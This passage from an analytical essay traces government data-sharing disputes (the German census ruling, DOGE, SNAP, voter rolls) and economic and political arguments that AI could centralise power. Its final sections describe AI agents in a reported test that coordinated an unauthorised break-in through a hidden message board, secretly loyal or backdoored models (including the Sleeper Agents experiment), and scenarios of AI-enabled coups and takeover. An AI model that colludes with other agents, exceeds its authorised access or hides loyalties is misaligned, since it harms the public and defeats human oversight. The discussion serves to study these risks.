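The 1988 law permits matching but slows it and requires a public record. Each agency's board consists of its own officials, so it can catch a careless match more easily than it can stop one that the agency's head is determined to carry out. The law mainly covers matches involving federal benefits and the federal payroll. It exempts matches done for statistics that identify nobody, and those that criminal investigators make once they are investigating a named person.

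### The German census judgment

West Germany planned a census for 1983 that would ask everyone about their home, job, schooling and religious membership, with fines for refusing to answer. The census law also let towns use the answers to correct their registers of residents. Many people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which suspended the census while it considered the case.

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets people decide who learns what about them. The judges reasoned that someone who doesn't know what the authorities have on file may stay away from a demonstration to be safe, and that a democracy suffers when people do this. They also thought that no data could be considered harmless any more, because computers let an office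 link any detail to others that can make it revealing.

On this basis, the court limited what parliament may allow. A law that compels people to give personal information must state precisely what the information is for. The state may not store identifiable data for purposes it has not yet decided on. An office also may not pass data on for another purpose, even under the general duty of German authorities to assist one another.

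Statistics are the main exception, since nobody can list every future use of a census in advance. In return, officials must keep the answers secret and remove identifying details as soon as possible. The court accepted nearly all the questions and allowed researchers to receive records without names and addresses. It struck down the clauses that sent individual answers to town registers, ministries and local planners. Parliament had promised that no office would use the answers against the person who gave them. The judges thought this promise gave little protection, because the registry offices passed data to other authorities, which could not tell that it came from the census.

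The German text, reproduced on the website freiheitsfoo (2013), applies the phrase "informational separation of powers" narrowly, to town governments. Many towns had no statistics office, so the clerk who handled the census answers might also deal with building permits. The court required towns to separate their statistical work from everything else they did. Lawyers later applied the phrase to the state as a whole. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 April 2013* (2013), the German Federal Constitutional Court allowed police and intelligence services to share a counter-terrorism database mainly because it helped them find out whom to ask. They could act on its contents directly only in urgent and exceptional cases.

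The 1983 judgment also gives a reason for separation that a ruler might accept out of self-interest. If people expect the tax office to read their census forms, some will lie. A government that ignores their wishes may gain for a while, but in time it will receive fewer and less accurate answers. This resembles Downs's law of counter control, with citizens in place of officials. According to the blog Adatvédelem mindenkinek (2023), the census took place in 1987, once parliament had added the safeguards.

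### The order of 20 March 2025

The German limits bind parliament, but an American president who dislikes the Privacy Act can try to use its exceptions. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) directs federal agency heads to give "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, data and software to officials whom the president or the agency heads choose. Its stated purpose is to find waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies had thirty days to withdraw guidance that hindered sharing. They also had to review the public notices that define their routine uses, and recommend which to change.

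The order seeks "unfettered access to comprehensive data" from every state programme that receives federal money, even when a private contractor holds the data. A separate clause gives the secretary of labour all records of unemployment benefits. But the order directs federal agencies, not states, and sets no penalty for a state that refuses. All of these instructions apply only as far as existing law allows. The order's definition of an agency excludes the president's own office, so the White House gains access to the agencies' files but does not have to share its own.

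The government has a serious case. The order mentions duplicated work, overpayments and fraud, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) adds better oversight of state programmes. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. No single office can detect some of this fraud. If a man claims unemployment benefit in two states, each state sees one ordinary claim. States also have little reason to look for errors in programmes that Washington pays for, because most of the savings go to Washington. Nextgov's *Ending data silos* (2025), an opinion article in favour of the order, calls the separate stores of data an obstacle to accountability. On this view, a government that cannot see the records of a programme it pays for has to trust the people it should be auditing.

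Critics reply that auditors rarely need everyone's file to find fraud. They can compare two lists and open only the records that conflict. A combined database gives thieves a single target, and officials can later use it for purposes they never announced. POGO, a group that investigates government waste, argues that the order ignores good data security practice and serves the administration's deportation plans.

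One early case supports the worry that data collected for one purpose will be used for another. The Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions, keeps a list of deaths to stop payments to people who have died. *The New York Times* reported in April 2025 that the agency had added more than 6,000 living immigrants to the list at the Trump administration's request, which would make it hard for them to work legally or use a bank.

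### Social Security and the staff inside the agency

By then the administration had found a way around the rule against disclosing records to another agency. On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a team launched by Elon Musk, and ordered agencies to set up DOGE teams. Once a team member worked for the Social Security Administration, showing him a file counted as disclosure within the agency, and the remaining legal question was whether he needed the file for his duties.

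The agency's acting head, Michelle King, left in February after a dispute over DOGE's access to its records. Trump replaced her with Leland Dudek, an official who had been helping DOGE. Two labour unions and an advocacy group sued in Maryland the same month. On 17 April a federal judge limited DOGE's access while the case continued. DOGE could still see records with the names removed, and particular people's files if it explained in writing why it needed them. An appeals court voted nine to six to leave these limits in place.

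The Supreme Court lifted these limits at the government's request on 6 June. In a short unsigned order, *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025), the Court listed the usual tests for such requests and concluded that the government had met them, without explaining how. It did not decide whether DOGE's access was lawful. Three of the nine justices would have kept the limits. Totenberg and Ononye (2025), in *Supreme Court grants DOGE access to confidential Social Security records*, report that the files include medical and mental health records and information from family courts.

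Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in her dissent that the government had never shown why it needed names. A former acting chief of staff at the agency had testified that fraud reviews normally begin with anonymous data and move to individual files only when something looks suspicious. The government complained that the lower courts were micromanaging its work and making it inefficient. That complaint has some force, since a team that must justify every file in a large investigation may miss patterns it did not expect. But the lower court had repeatedly asked why DOGE needed full access and found the answers imprecise and contradictory.

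The president's hold over the agency came from his power to replace its head, which he used before his team obtained full access to its data. With that access, the agency lost its chance to refuse particular requests, and with it the real authority that came from being the only body that could search the files. The team's members could now search them without persuading the agency's career staff that each request was justified.

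The agency also became less able to account for where its data went. In August 2025 its chief data officer, Charles Borges, filed a whistleblower complaint saying DOGE staff had copied the records of more than 300 million people to a cloud server without proper oversight. The agency said the data was secure. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the Maryland court that a DOGE team member had signed a "voter data agreement" with a political group that hoped to overturn election results. It added that the agency had seen no evidence that the group received any data.

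### Food aid and the power to withhold money

A president cannot dismiss state officials, so the federal government had to press the states in other ways. SNAP, the largest federal food programme, helps about 40 million people buy groceries. The federal government pays for the benefits, and the states run the programme and share the administrative costs. In May 2025 the Department of Agriculture cited the March order and asked the states for the name, birth date, address and Social Security number of everyone who had applied for SNAP since January 2020. It warned that states could lose federal money if they refused.

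More than half the states complied. About twenty others sued in California, and in October 2025 a federal judge there barred the department from withholding money from them while the case continued. The government later sued Michigan to obtain its records. On 13 October 2026 a Michigan judge paused that suit because the California court was considering the same central question, according to *Feds' Mich. SNAP Records Fight Paused Pending Calif. Ruling* (Varona, 2026).

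In this dispute the government used its control over the states' funding to demand data. It is less clear that the data would increase that control. Under a law of July 2025, a state that makes too many payment errors will have to pay between 5 and 15 per cent of the cost of the benefits it distributes from October 2027, or $100 million to $300 million a year for a state that distributes $2 billion. But the department already estimates each state's error rate from a sample of households and does not need the other files to do so.

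The best argument for collecting every record is that a sample cannot show when someone is claiming food aid in two states. Congress had already ordered another solution in 2018, a national clearing house for food aid. Each state uses the same formula to turn an applicant's name, birth date and Social Security number into a code. The clearing house looks for identical codes and alerts those states, so the federal government does not need a list of names. Complete records might still help investigators find other kinds of fraud, such as networks of false identities.

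The department has also tried to use food aid money to influence state policies on immigration, gender and diversity, and this required no data on applicants. In June 2026 a federal judge sided with 20 states and halted an attempt to impose such conditions on food aid (ABC News, *Judge halts Trump administration efforts to impose conditions on SNAP*, 2026). On 16 November a judge refused to dismiss the states' lawsuit over the conditions (Higham, *20 States Win Right to Pursue Lawsuit Over Trump SNAP Benefit Rules*, 2026). The government's main hold over these states was therefore its power to withhold money, whether or not it had their records, and the courts had limited that power in both disputes.

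### Voter rolls

American states run elections, including those for president and Congress. In 2025 the Justice Department began asking them for complete copies of their voter rolls. In July it wrote to Delaware to request each voter's name, birth date, address, and either a driver's licence number or the last four digits of a Social Security number. The state's election commissioner declined, and the department sued him in December.

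The department relied on a 1960 civil rights law, which requires officials to keep voting records that "come into" their possession and lets the attorney general inspect them. Congress passed it to stop Southern officials from destroying Black citizens' applications to vote. In November 2026 a judge dismissed the Delaware case, reasoning that an electronic roll the state creates itself never comes into its possession. This reasoning is narrow and would still let the department inspect the forms that voters fill in. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware federal judge dismisses DOJ case asking for electronic voter info* (2026) counts nearly 30 similar cases that the department has lost. An appeals court had rejected the department's demand for Michigan's roll in June, according to Harding's *Trump admin loses again in bid for Michigan voter rolls* (2026).

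The department's best argument is that only citizens may vote in federal elections, and only the federal government has the immigration records needed to check. A state that refuses to compare its voter roll with those records may never find an ineligible voter. But studies have consistently found that noncitizens rarely vote, and checks for something so rare produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a state has 5 million registered voters, of whom 500 are not citizens, and a check finds 95 per cent of them. The share of citizens on the resulting list depends on how often the check wrongly flags a citizen, for example because a database hasn't been updated since she was naturalized.

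| Citizens wrongly flagged | Citizens on the list | Noncitizens on the list | Citizens as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50,000 | 475 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 475 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 475 | 51% |

A check that wrongly flags only one citizen in 10,000 still produces a list on which half the people are entitled to vote. Such a list may be useful for starting an investigation, but it is a poor reason to remove anyone from the rolls. The verification rule in the 1988 matching law is meant to address this problem, but it protects people's benefits, not their voter registration.

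Eighteen states gave the Justice Department the voter rolls it wanted, according to CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls* (2026). State independence evidently protects records only where state officials disagree with the president. The department shared data it had obtained with Homeland Security Investigations, part of the immigration enforcement agency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026). It planned to compare the rolls with immigration databases and press states to remove the people it identified.

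On 9 October 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down this policy, relying partly on the Privacy Act. She called it "the federal government's attempt to decide who gets to vote", a power that the Constitution leaves to the states. Her ruling also barred the department from using the files of states that had cooperated (Rivas 2026, *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ’s nationwide voter roll crusade*). On 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, she refused to suspend the ruling during an appeal (Berg 2026, *DOJ Loses Bid To Revive Voter Roll Checks Ahead Of Election*).

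The Supreme Court was more favourable to matching by states. In September it overturned an earlier ruling by Sooknanan and let states check their voter rolls against SAVE, a Homeland Security program that has wrongly flagged some citizens. Each state receives the results and decides for itself whether to act on them. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the effect on the midterms was small because federal law restricts mass removals of voters shortly before an election.

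In California the Justice Department tried to use a list of names to control election officials directly. It had identified about 20,000 voters as possible noncitizens and demanded that the state set their ballots aside. It threatened to prosecute workers who counted them, and federal authorities sent grand jury subpoenas to election clerks in Los Angeles and Orange counties, according to The News International's *US appeals court ends legal fight over 20,000 California election ballots*. Without names, the department could not have told a clerk which ballots to set aside, so in this case information did give it a new power over clerks, at least for a time.

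Within days, on 30 October, an appeals court rejected the demand, and a federal judge barred the government from threatening or coercing election officials in any state over such claims, as Scripps News' *Judge throws out DOJ attempt to delay certification of Alaska Senate race* (2026) reports. The Supreme Court declined to step in. The department dropped the case after the election, since officials could no longer stop the ballots from being counted.

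Federal prosecutors could still charge individual voters without any state's cooperation. UA.News' *US Justice Department withdraws appeal over California voter rolls*, which summarises reporting by *The Independent*, says prosecutors charged 197 people in 26 states with election offences in the two months before the vote. It is unclear how many of these cases began with matched data. A *Washington Post* review found only one new case after 3 November, although the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said hundreds of investigations were continuing.

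## AI and the value of local knowledge, 2021 to 2026

The laws on government data deal with facts already recorded, but much of a subordinate's real authority comes from unrecorded knowledge, such as which farmer always pays late and which road floods first. Hayek thought a planner could never collect such knowledge in time to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argued in September 2025 that AI may change this, and worked out when moving decisions to the centre would then make economic sense.

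Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist at Stanford. Zoë Hitzig is an economist at Harvard who also listed OpenAI as an affiliation when she presented the paper. They write about "transformative AI", meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do, so their argument is more about where the technology might lead than about what companies can buy today.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in the same chain. Each café has assets, such as its premises and ovens. The three parties first agree who will own these assets. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they bargain over the proceeds, and anyone who owns an asset can threaten to withdraw it.

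The model settles the bargain with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Imagine the three joining the business one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. Each party receives the average of what it adds when it arrives. The result depends on two quantities:

- The coordination gain, λ (lambda), is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters can use both cafés' assets together instead of only one café's.
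- Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value that she could still produce without headquarters. This is not the α in Williamson's model of hierarchies.

Suppose an extra hour of her effort is worth 6 when she works with only headquarters and her own café's assets. In two of the six orders she arrives last, and the hour is worth the same whoever owns the cafés. In one order she arrives just after headquarters. If headquarters owns both cafés, the hour is worth 6λ in that order, which adds λ to her average across the six. In the other three orders she arrives before headquarters and produces nothing because she owns nothing.

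If she owns her café, the hour is worth 6 in the order where she follows headquarters and 6α in the three where she precedes it. Together these contribute 1 + 3α. Central ownership therefore gives her a stronger reason to work hard if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold everyone tries harder and total surplus is larger. Central ownership may still be better below the threshold, because the condition doesn't include the value of headquarters' extra effort.

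The condition concerns efficiency and assumes that the parties choose the owner together. A ruler can take control without his governors' consent, and he may do so when λ is only 1.1 because he prefers a large share of a smaller total. The managers may also lose from a change that raises the total, like the shopkeeper in Brynjolfsson and Benzell's example, whose share fell to zero.

The model also rules out any alliance between the two managers, a restriction Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take from a 1977 paper by Myerson. This makes the chain a perfect hub-and-spoke structure. In two of the six orders, both managers arrive before headquarters, but the second to arrive cannot combine her café with the first one's. If the managers could combine their cafés, and gained as much from doing so as headquarters does, the threshold would rise to (1 + 2α)/(1 − α), which is 1.75 when α is 0.2, and 4 instead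 of 2.5 when α is 0.5. The case for central ownership therefore depends more on keeping the managers apart when they can do more without headquarters.

### When the knowledge can be moved

In the next version, each café also needs its manager's local knowledge, without which its ovens are useless. If the managers cannot pass on this knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning the other café when it bargains with one manager alone, because it would still lack the other manager's knowledge. Her extra hour then contributes only 1 under central ownership and 1 + 3α if she owns her café. Headquarters' incentives are the same either way. The managers should therefore own their cafés, however large λ is, which restates Hayek's conclusion as a result about ownership.

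If headquarters can copy local knowledge, the first condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways AI makes copying possible. It can digitise records that were available but hard to search. It can learn unwritten skills from traces of people at work, such as transcripts of an expert's conversations with customers. It can find patterns that no person knew, as fraud detection systems do.

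Brynjolfsson and Hitzig presented a simpler version of their model at the workshop, with one headquarters and one local entrepreneur. Once the knowledge could move, the better owner was whichever party's effort mattered more, so copying the knowledge does not by itself favour headquarters. In the abstract of the published chapter, they write that powerful AI "can shift" the best place for control, which is slightly more cautious than "shifts" in the September draft.

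The model leaves out the manager's reaction to the copying. If she expects headquarters to use her knowledge to replace her, she has a reason to keep it out of the system, as Soviet ministries kept figures from Gosplan. Local knowledge also goes out of date, so even if headquarters learns everything she knows about the neighbourhood this year, somebody still has to notice when the neighbourhood changes.

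### Ten branches

Even with all the knowledge available, a headquarters run by people could not think about every branch at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information per second. They let K stand for the number of branches headquarters can process, out of N in total. If all the managers are alike, central ownership produces a larger surplus when

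λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten branches, the thresholds are:

| Branches headquarters can process (K) | Threshold for λ if α is 0.2 | Threshold for λ if α is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 8.06 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.61 |

When α is 0.2 and headquarters can process half of the ten branches, a manager's effort has to be worth about two and a half times as much under joint direction. If AI lets headquarters process all ten, it only has to be worth a quarter more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is already raising K. By 2025, some models could take in hundreds or even a couple of thousand pages at once and search much larger collections for relevant material.

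These thresholds, like the first one, are sufficient conditions. The high figures in the top rows depend on a harsh assumption. In the formula, a branch that headquarters owns but cannot process contributes nothing when headquarters bargains with its manager. If such a branch could operate as before, without the coordination gain, the threshold at K = 5 and α = 0.2 would be 1.49 instead of 2.49. A headquarters with limited capacity could then take over all ten branches, leave half of them largely alone and still gain.

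### Earlier versions of the argument

Brynjolfsson set out much of this argument in 2021 in an essay with the computer scientist Andrew Ng, which appears in UNESCO and Mila's *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2023). The essay starts from the idea that decisions and the knowledge needed to make them should be in the same place. Hayek wanted the people who had the knowledge to make the decisions, but computer networks made it possible to send their knowledge to whoever already had the authority to decide.

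Brynjolfsson and Ng also describe a cycle that favours whoever is ahead. A better product attracts more users, whose behaviour provides more data, which makes the product better. To benefit fully, a company has to combine its data, because engineers cannot find connections between databases that separate executives control. By the same logic, a central government has a reason to object to separate ministry records. Brynjolfsson and Ng do not think centralization is inevitable. They suggest designing systems that work together without pooling everything in one place, and strengthening democratic checks on decisions made by machines.

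Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) makes an older argument, which concerns loyalty more than knowledge. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. Companies stop growing at some point partly because employees with different goals hide information, compete for promotion and need supervision. A company staffed by copies of one AI, all trying to do what its chief executive wants, would avoid most of these problems. One copy could ask another what it knew and get an honest answer. Dai concluded that such companies could grow much larger, and that a government might put its whole economy under one AI that answered to a supreme leader or a small group.

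The principal-agent problem disappears in Dai's scenario, whereas the managers in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model still have their own interests, and headquarters has to give them reasons to make an effort. Dai's argument also depends on his assumption that AI reliably does what one person intends.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that shared goals would not remove every inefficiency. In his experience, a large company's plan was too big and complicated for any one person to understand. Williamson's model also includes losses that shared goals do not remove. Dai replied that loyal divisions could operate almost like separate companies, with a chief executive who stepped in only when coordination was valuable. Shah answered that if the divisions no longer had outside rivals, the chief executive would find it harder to tell which ones were doing badly. Shah came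 to agree that conflicting interests probably hurt companies more than complexity does, while Dai remained somewhat unsure.

Shah and Dai disagreed more about politics. Shah expected competition law to restrain companies and voters to restrain governments, and worried most about governments that voters no longer controlled. Dai thought countries that resisted centralization would fall behind those that did not. Shah answered that a less efficient country doesn't vanish, so governments would centralize to avoid falling behind only if they had thought the argument through and believed it. Dai noted that many Western intellectuals had once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, which he took as a warning about predictions like his own.

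### What might keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several reasons why decisions might stay with people on the spot. One is that AI learns best from common cases, which it has seen many times. People can often learn from one or two examples, and radiologists still have an advantage with unusual scans. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI will gradually learn rarer cases too, and their slides add that the objection conflicts with the workshop's premise. That is reasonable in a thought experiment about AI that can do everything, but the objection stands for any less capable AI, and rare cases matter greatly in government. An official who handles only the five cases in a hundred that the system cannot will also get little practice for emergencies such as floods.

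Distance can also matter. A vehicle on Mars cannot wait minutes for instructions from Earth, and a drone in combat may have only milliseconds to act. But few tax offices or courts face such deadlines. Faster messages also did not stop Lord Lytton from forcing London to act.

No one can write a contract or an order that covers everything that might happen, so even an organisation made up entirely of AI systems might have to let some of them decide on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig respond that, in several recent studies, a single AI agent did as well as a group of agents, or better. But those studies measured performance on set tasks, so they are weak evidence about who should make the final decision when something unexpected happens.

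The law can also require doctors, pilots or judges to be human, or stop an organisation from pooling its data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this but regard it as a political matter. People may want a human judge even when a machine would be more accurate, and a legislature can protect that preference for as long as it chooses.

AI may strengthen people far from the center, and this is the objection that fits most naturally into the model. The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that headquarters has much unwritten knowledge of its own. A café chain's head office understands marketing and supply, while the franchise manual already spells out many of the local manager's decisions. If AI can copy head office's skills, a manager might open her own café without the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams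 without it in an innovation challenge.

In the model, this means a higher α. If AI raises α from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold for two cafés rises from 1.6 to 2.5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that copying can work in this direction, but expect coordination to favour the centre where branches depend heavily on one another.

If AI helps both sides at once, the net effect depends partly on what happens in the branches that headquarters cannot process. Suppose that in a chain of ten branches K rises from 5 to 10 while α rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Under Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formula, the threshold falls from 2.49 to 1.61, which makes centralization easier to justify. If the branches that headquarters cannot process instead carry on as before, the threshold rises from 1.49 to 1.61, which makes centralization slightly harder to justify. Better evidence about those branches is therefore needed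 to determine from the model which effect is stronger.

Goldfarb's case also depends on who can get the technology. He expects AI to spread as widely as personal computers and mobile phones did, especially if several companies compete and some models are open for anyone to use. He gives online marketplaces as an example of coordination without central decisions, since a platform handles payments and delivery while thousands of sellers run their own businesses. But those sellers work within a hub-and-spoke structure that the platform controls. They deal mainly with the platform, which can see all their sales and change its terms.

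### What firms have done so far

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence is mostly about company size. The four largest retailers' share of the American market rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent, and companies that invest more in information technology tend to grow larger. Most of this growth happened before modern AI. Market share is also a poor guide to who makes decisions, because a large company can delegate a great deal, as Walmart did to its department heads. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list the more direct question, whether adopting AI leads companies to centralize authority, as a subject for future research.

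The closest evidence concerns an older technology, predictive analytics, which is software that uses past data to forecast things such as demand or equipment failures. Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian studied its use in more than 25,000 American factories, according to the Kenan Institute, a research centre at the University of North Carolina. Factories that used more of this software left fewer decisions to local managers, gave headquarters more control over data collection and spent less on managers' pay. They also set more accurate targets and tied workers' bonuses, promotions and dismissals more closely to measured performance. This is what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would predict, but companies that already preferred central control may have been keener to buy the software.

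Other software seems to have moved decisions down the hierarchy instead of up. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* examines tools that help teams organise shared work, which are not necessarily AI. After companies adopted them, the proportion of managers fell by 3.2 per cent, and job advertisements used words about working in decentralized settings 5 to 7 per cent more. The study concludes that the tools reduced the need for supervision rather than helping managers supervise more people. The factories also economised on managers, though decisions there moved up, so a company that cuts its middle managers after adopting AI could be moving decisions in either direction.

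Studies published in 2026 have mostly measured where companies use AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, find that workers use it in 23 per cent of American firms, which employ 41 per cent of the workforce. They usually use it to write, search for information or analyse documents. Sometimes the firm adopts AI first and sometimes workers start using it on their own, which fits Goldfarb's account better than the idea that headquarters installs AI as a new system of control. But a manager who drafts her reports with AI may not have gained any authority. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) compares how people at different levels of an organisation use ChatGPT, and it doesn't show whose decisions count either.

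The theoretical paper *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that where AI leads to lasting centralization, most employees will lose autonomy, but those who manage the AI will not.

Researchers could run a direct test by asking the same companies the questions from Bloom and colleagues' survey of factory managers before and after they introduce AI. They would also have to record who in each company received it. At a consulting firm, junior staff who receive AI may ask senior colleagues for help less often, while partners who receive the same AI may start making decisions they used to leave to others.

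## AI and the need for other people's cooperation, 2025 to 2026

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's economic case for centralization, headquarters still has managers to bargain with. Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev at his holiday home and announced they were taking over. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days.

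Subordinates can also limit a ruler less openly, by delaying an order or leaking it to a journalist. Several researchers argue that AI could remove these limits by doing the work of officials and soldiers, even if courts, ministries and elections continue. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, described such a future in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, using AI systems biased towards the technology companies that run them. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best state benefits, and a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment.

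### How many people have to agree

Suppose an illegal order needs 500 people to carry it out, and each has a one-in-100 chance of warning a judge or a journalist beforehand. The chance that nobody gives a warning is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. It rises to about 60 per cent if the order needs only 50 people, and to about 90 per cent if it needs ten.

Large projects have always needed many people. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such projects have had to convince these people that the work was good, or at least acceptable. AI could do much of this work instead, and copies of one model would not refuse orders independently, as people do. Because the copies have had the same training, they may all refuse an order or all obey it. Their response then depends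 heavily on who trained the model and for what purpose.

The need for other people's cooperation has never been an absolute limit on rulers. Hadshar points out that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. One official's refusal also achieves little if a willing replacement is available, as Leland Dudek was when Michelle King left the Social Security Administration.

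Myerson's model shows why a ruler might want machines to fight for him even if they cost as much as his captains. His position would be worth just as much, but he would not have to make anyone a believable promise, so he would have no reason to hold a court where his supporters could turn against him.

### Loyal, secretly loyal and exclusive systems

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three developments that would make it easier for a small group to seize power. One is that leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. An official can put the law above her superior, but an AI system might not unless it was trained to. A head of state who wanted to cancel an election could then give the order to systems that would carry it out even if doing so broke the law.

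AI models could also have hidden loyalties. A company's chief executive might have a model trained to behave normally while secretly serving him. If the company used that model to help build the next one, the loyalty could pass to later models, including those the government bought. The government would think it controlled these systems until its interests conflicted with his.

Nobody has shown that any model in use has a hidden loyalty to a person, but experiments show that a model can hide a learned behaviour. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A simple trigger like this is much easier to instil than a lasting loyalty that must guide a model in situations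 nobody foresaw.

The third development is exclusive access. If only a few people in a company or government could use the most capable systems, they could plan and persuade far better than anyone trying to stop them. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, because outsiders would have to look for them with weaker tools.

### When a government no longer needs its taxpayers

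Ordinary people might also lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI supplies the revenue and does the work, governments have less reason to listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think this could follow from existing trends and incentives, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI system.

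Suppose a government collects 100 a year, of which 80 comes from taxes on wages. A year-long strike by a quarter of all workers would cost it about 20. If AI companies paid 90 of the 100 and wage taxes supplied only 10, the same strike would cost it about 2.5. The workers would still have the right to strike, but they would have much less bargaining power.

Oil-rich states offer a rough test, because their governments can also live on income that depends little on their citizens' work. Michael Ross found in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) that countries exporting more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011) and found no such effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. Such income may therefore do less damage where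 citizens already have strong institutions. But oil has never replaced a country's soldiers or civil servants, so the comparison probably understates what AI could do.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, questions the assumption, made by Kulveit and colleagues and in similar accounts, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. AI companies need customers with money to spend, and chip factories and power stations need a society stable enough to run them. If people lost their incomes and governments stopped responding to them, the unrest might slow AI progress before people had fully lost their influence. Kulveit and colleagues would be right only if machines replaced people's labour quickly enough to make up for the disruption.

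### How the steps could reinforce one another

Hadshar doubts that a single cause would be enough, and worries most about a combination of power grabs, economic change and damage to people's ability to understand what is happening. Whoever gains control of a government or a leading company can direct both money and information. Concentrated wealth buys political influence, which makes another power grab easier. People who don't understand what is happening are slow to resist power grabs or the concentration of wealth.

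In her invented example, a company called Apex supplies the AI systems for a council that oversees American AI development. When the president proposes to block one of Apex's mergers, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the systems of Apex and its partner draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members see, so the executives don't need to seize control openly, though they could.

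The Apex story is mostly about information. The Ming emperors' secretaries also drafted replies that were easier to approve than to reject. Other parts of the argument concern labour and force, as the table shows.

| Step | Effect on information | Effect on labour or force |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces officials and soldiers | Fewer people are left to leak | A leader needs fewer people to obey |
| Someone builds in hidden loyalties | Buyers do not know whom a system serves | The system can act for its secret master |
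| A small group has the best AI | It can plan and persuade better | It can do more work without other people |
| AI profits replace taxes on wages | Little direct effect | Strikes and tax refusal do less harm |
| AI drafts proposals and filters briefings | Its owner influences what officials see and sign | Little direct effect |
| AI advisers favour their makers | The public notices less and finds it harder to organise | Little direct effect |

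Control over information matters most while people can still refuse to work, fight or pay. A ruler who no longer needed them to do any of these things could let them know exactly what he was doing. The Soviet party needed secrecy partly because it depended on so many people to keep the country running.

### Would the machines obey?

All of this assumes that AI systems do what the people in charge want. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report for the testing organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated the attack on an unauthorised shared message board. Greenblatt's summary (2026) gives the number of these agents as about 1,200.

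OpenAI had therefore failed to enforce the separation that a hub-and-spoke structure requires. The agents' behavior also showed that copies do not always act alike. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and declined to take part, in a passage quoted under the report's LessWrong edition, but this did not stop the others.

A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* raised the related objection that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power, and cannot easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. If the AI systems have aims of their own, this reliance may make it easy for them to take over. The principal-agent problem would then return, and would be worse than it was for a caliph, who could at least dismiss a governor and appoint another.

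This danger might discourage a careful plotter, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, but a reckless leader might try anyway. A failed attempt could leave power with the machines instead of returning it to the public. The Hugging Face case also doesn't show that a system would disobey its owner on everything that mattered to him. A system could obey most orders and still be dangerous when it disobeyed.

### Would everyone else have them too?

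If courts, journalists, opposition parties and rival companies had AI as good as the government's, they could more easily check what the government was doing and organise against it. Hadshar says she would worry much less if AI increased everyone's abilities equally. But she expects the rich to benefit most, because they can buy more computing power, and the leading developers to keep some of their best systems to themselves.

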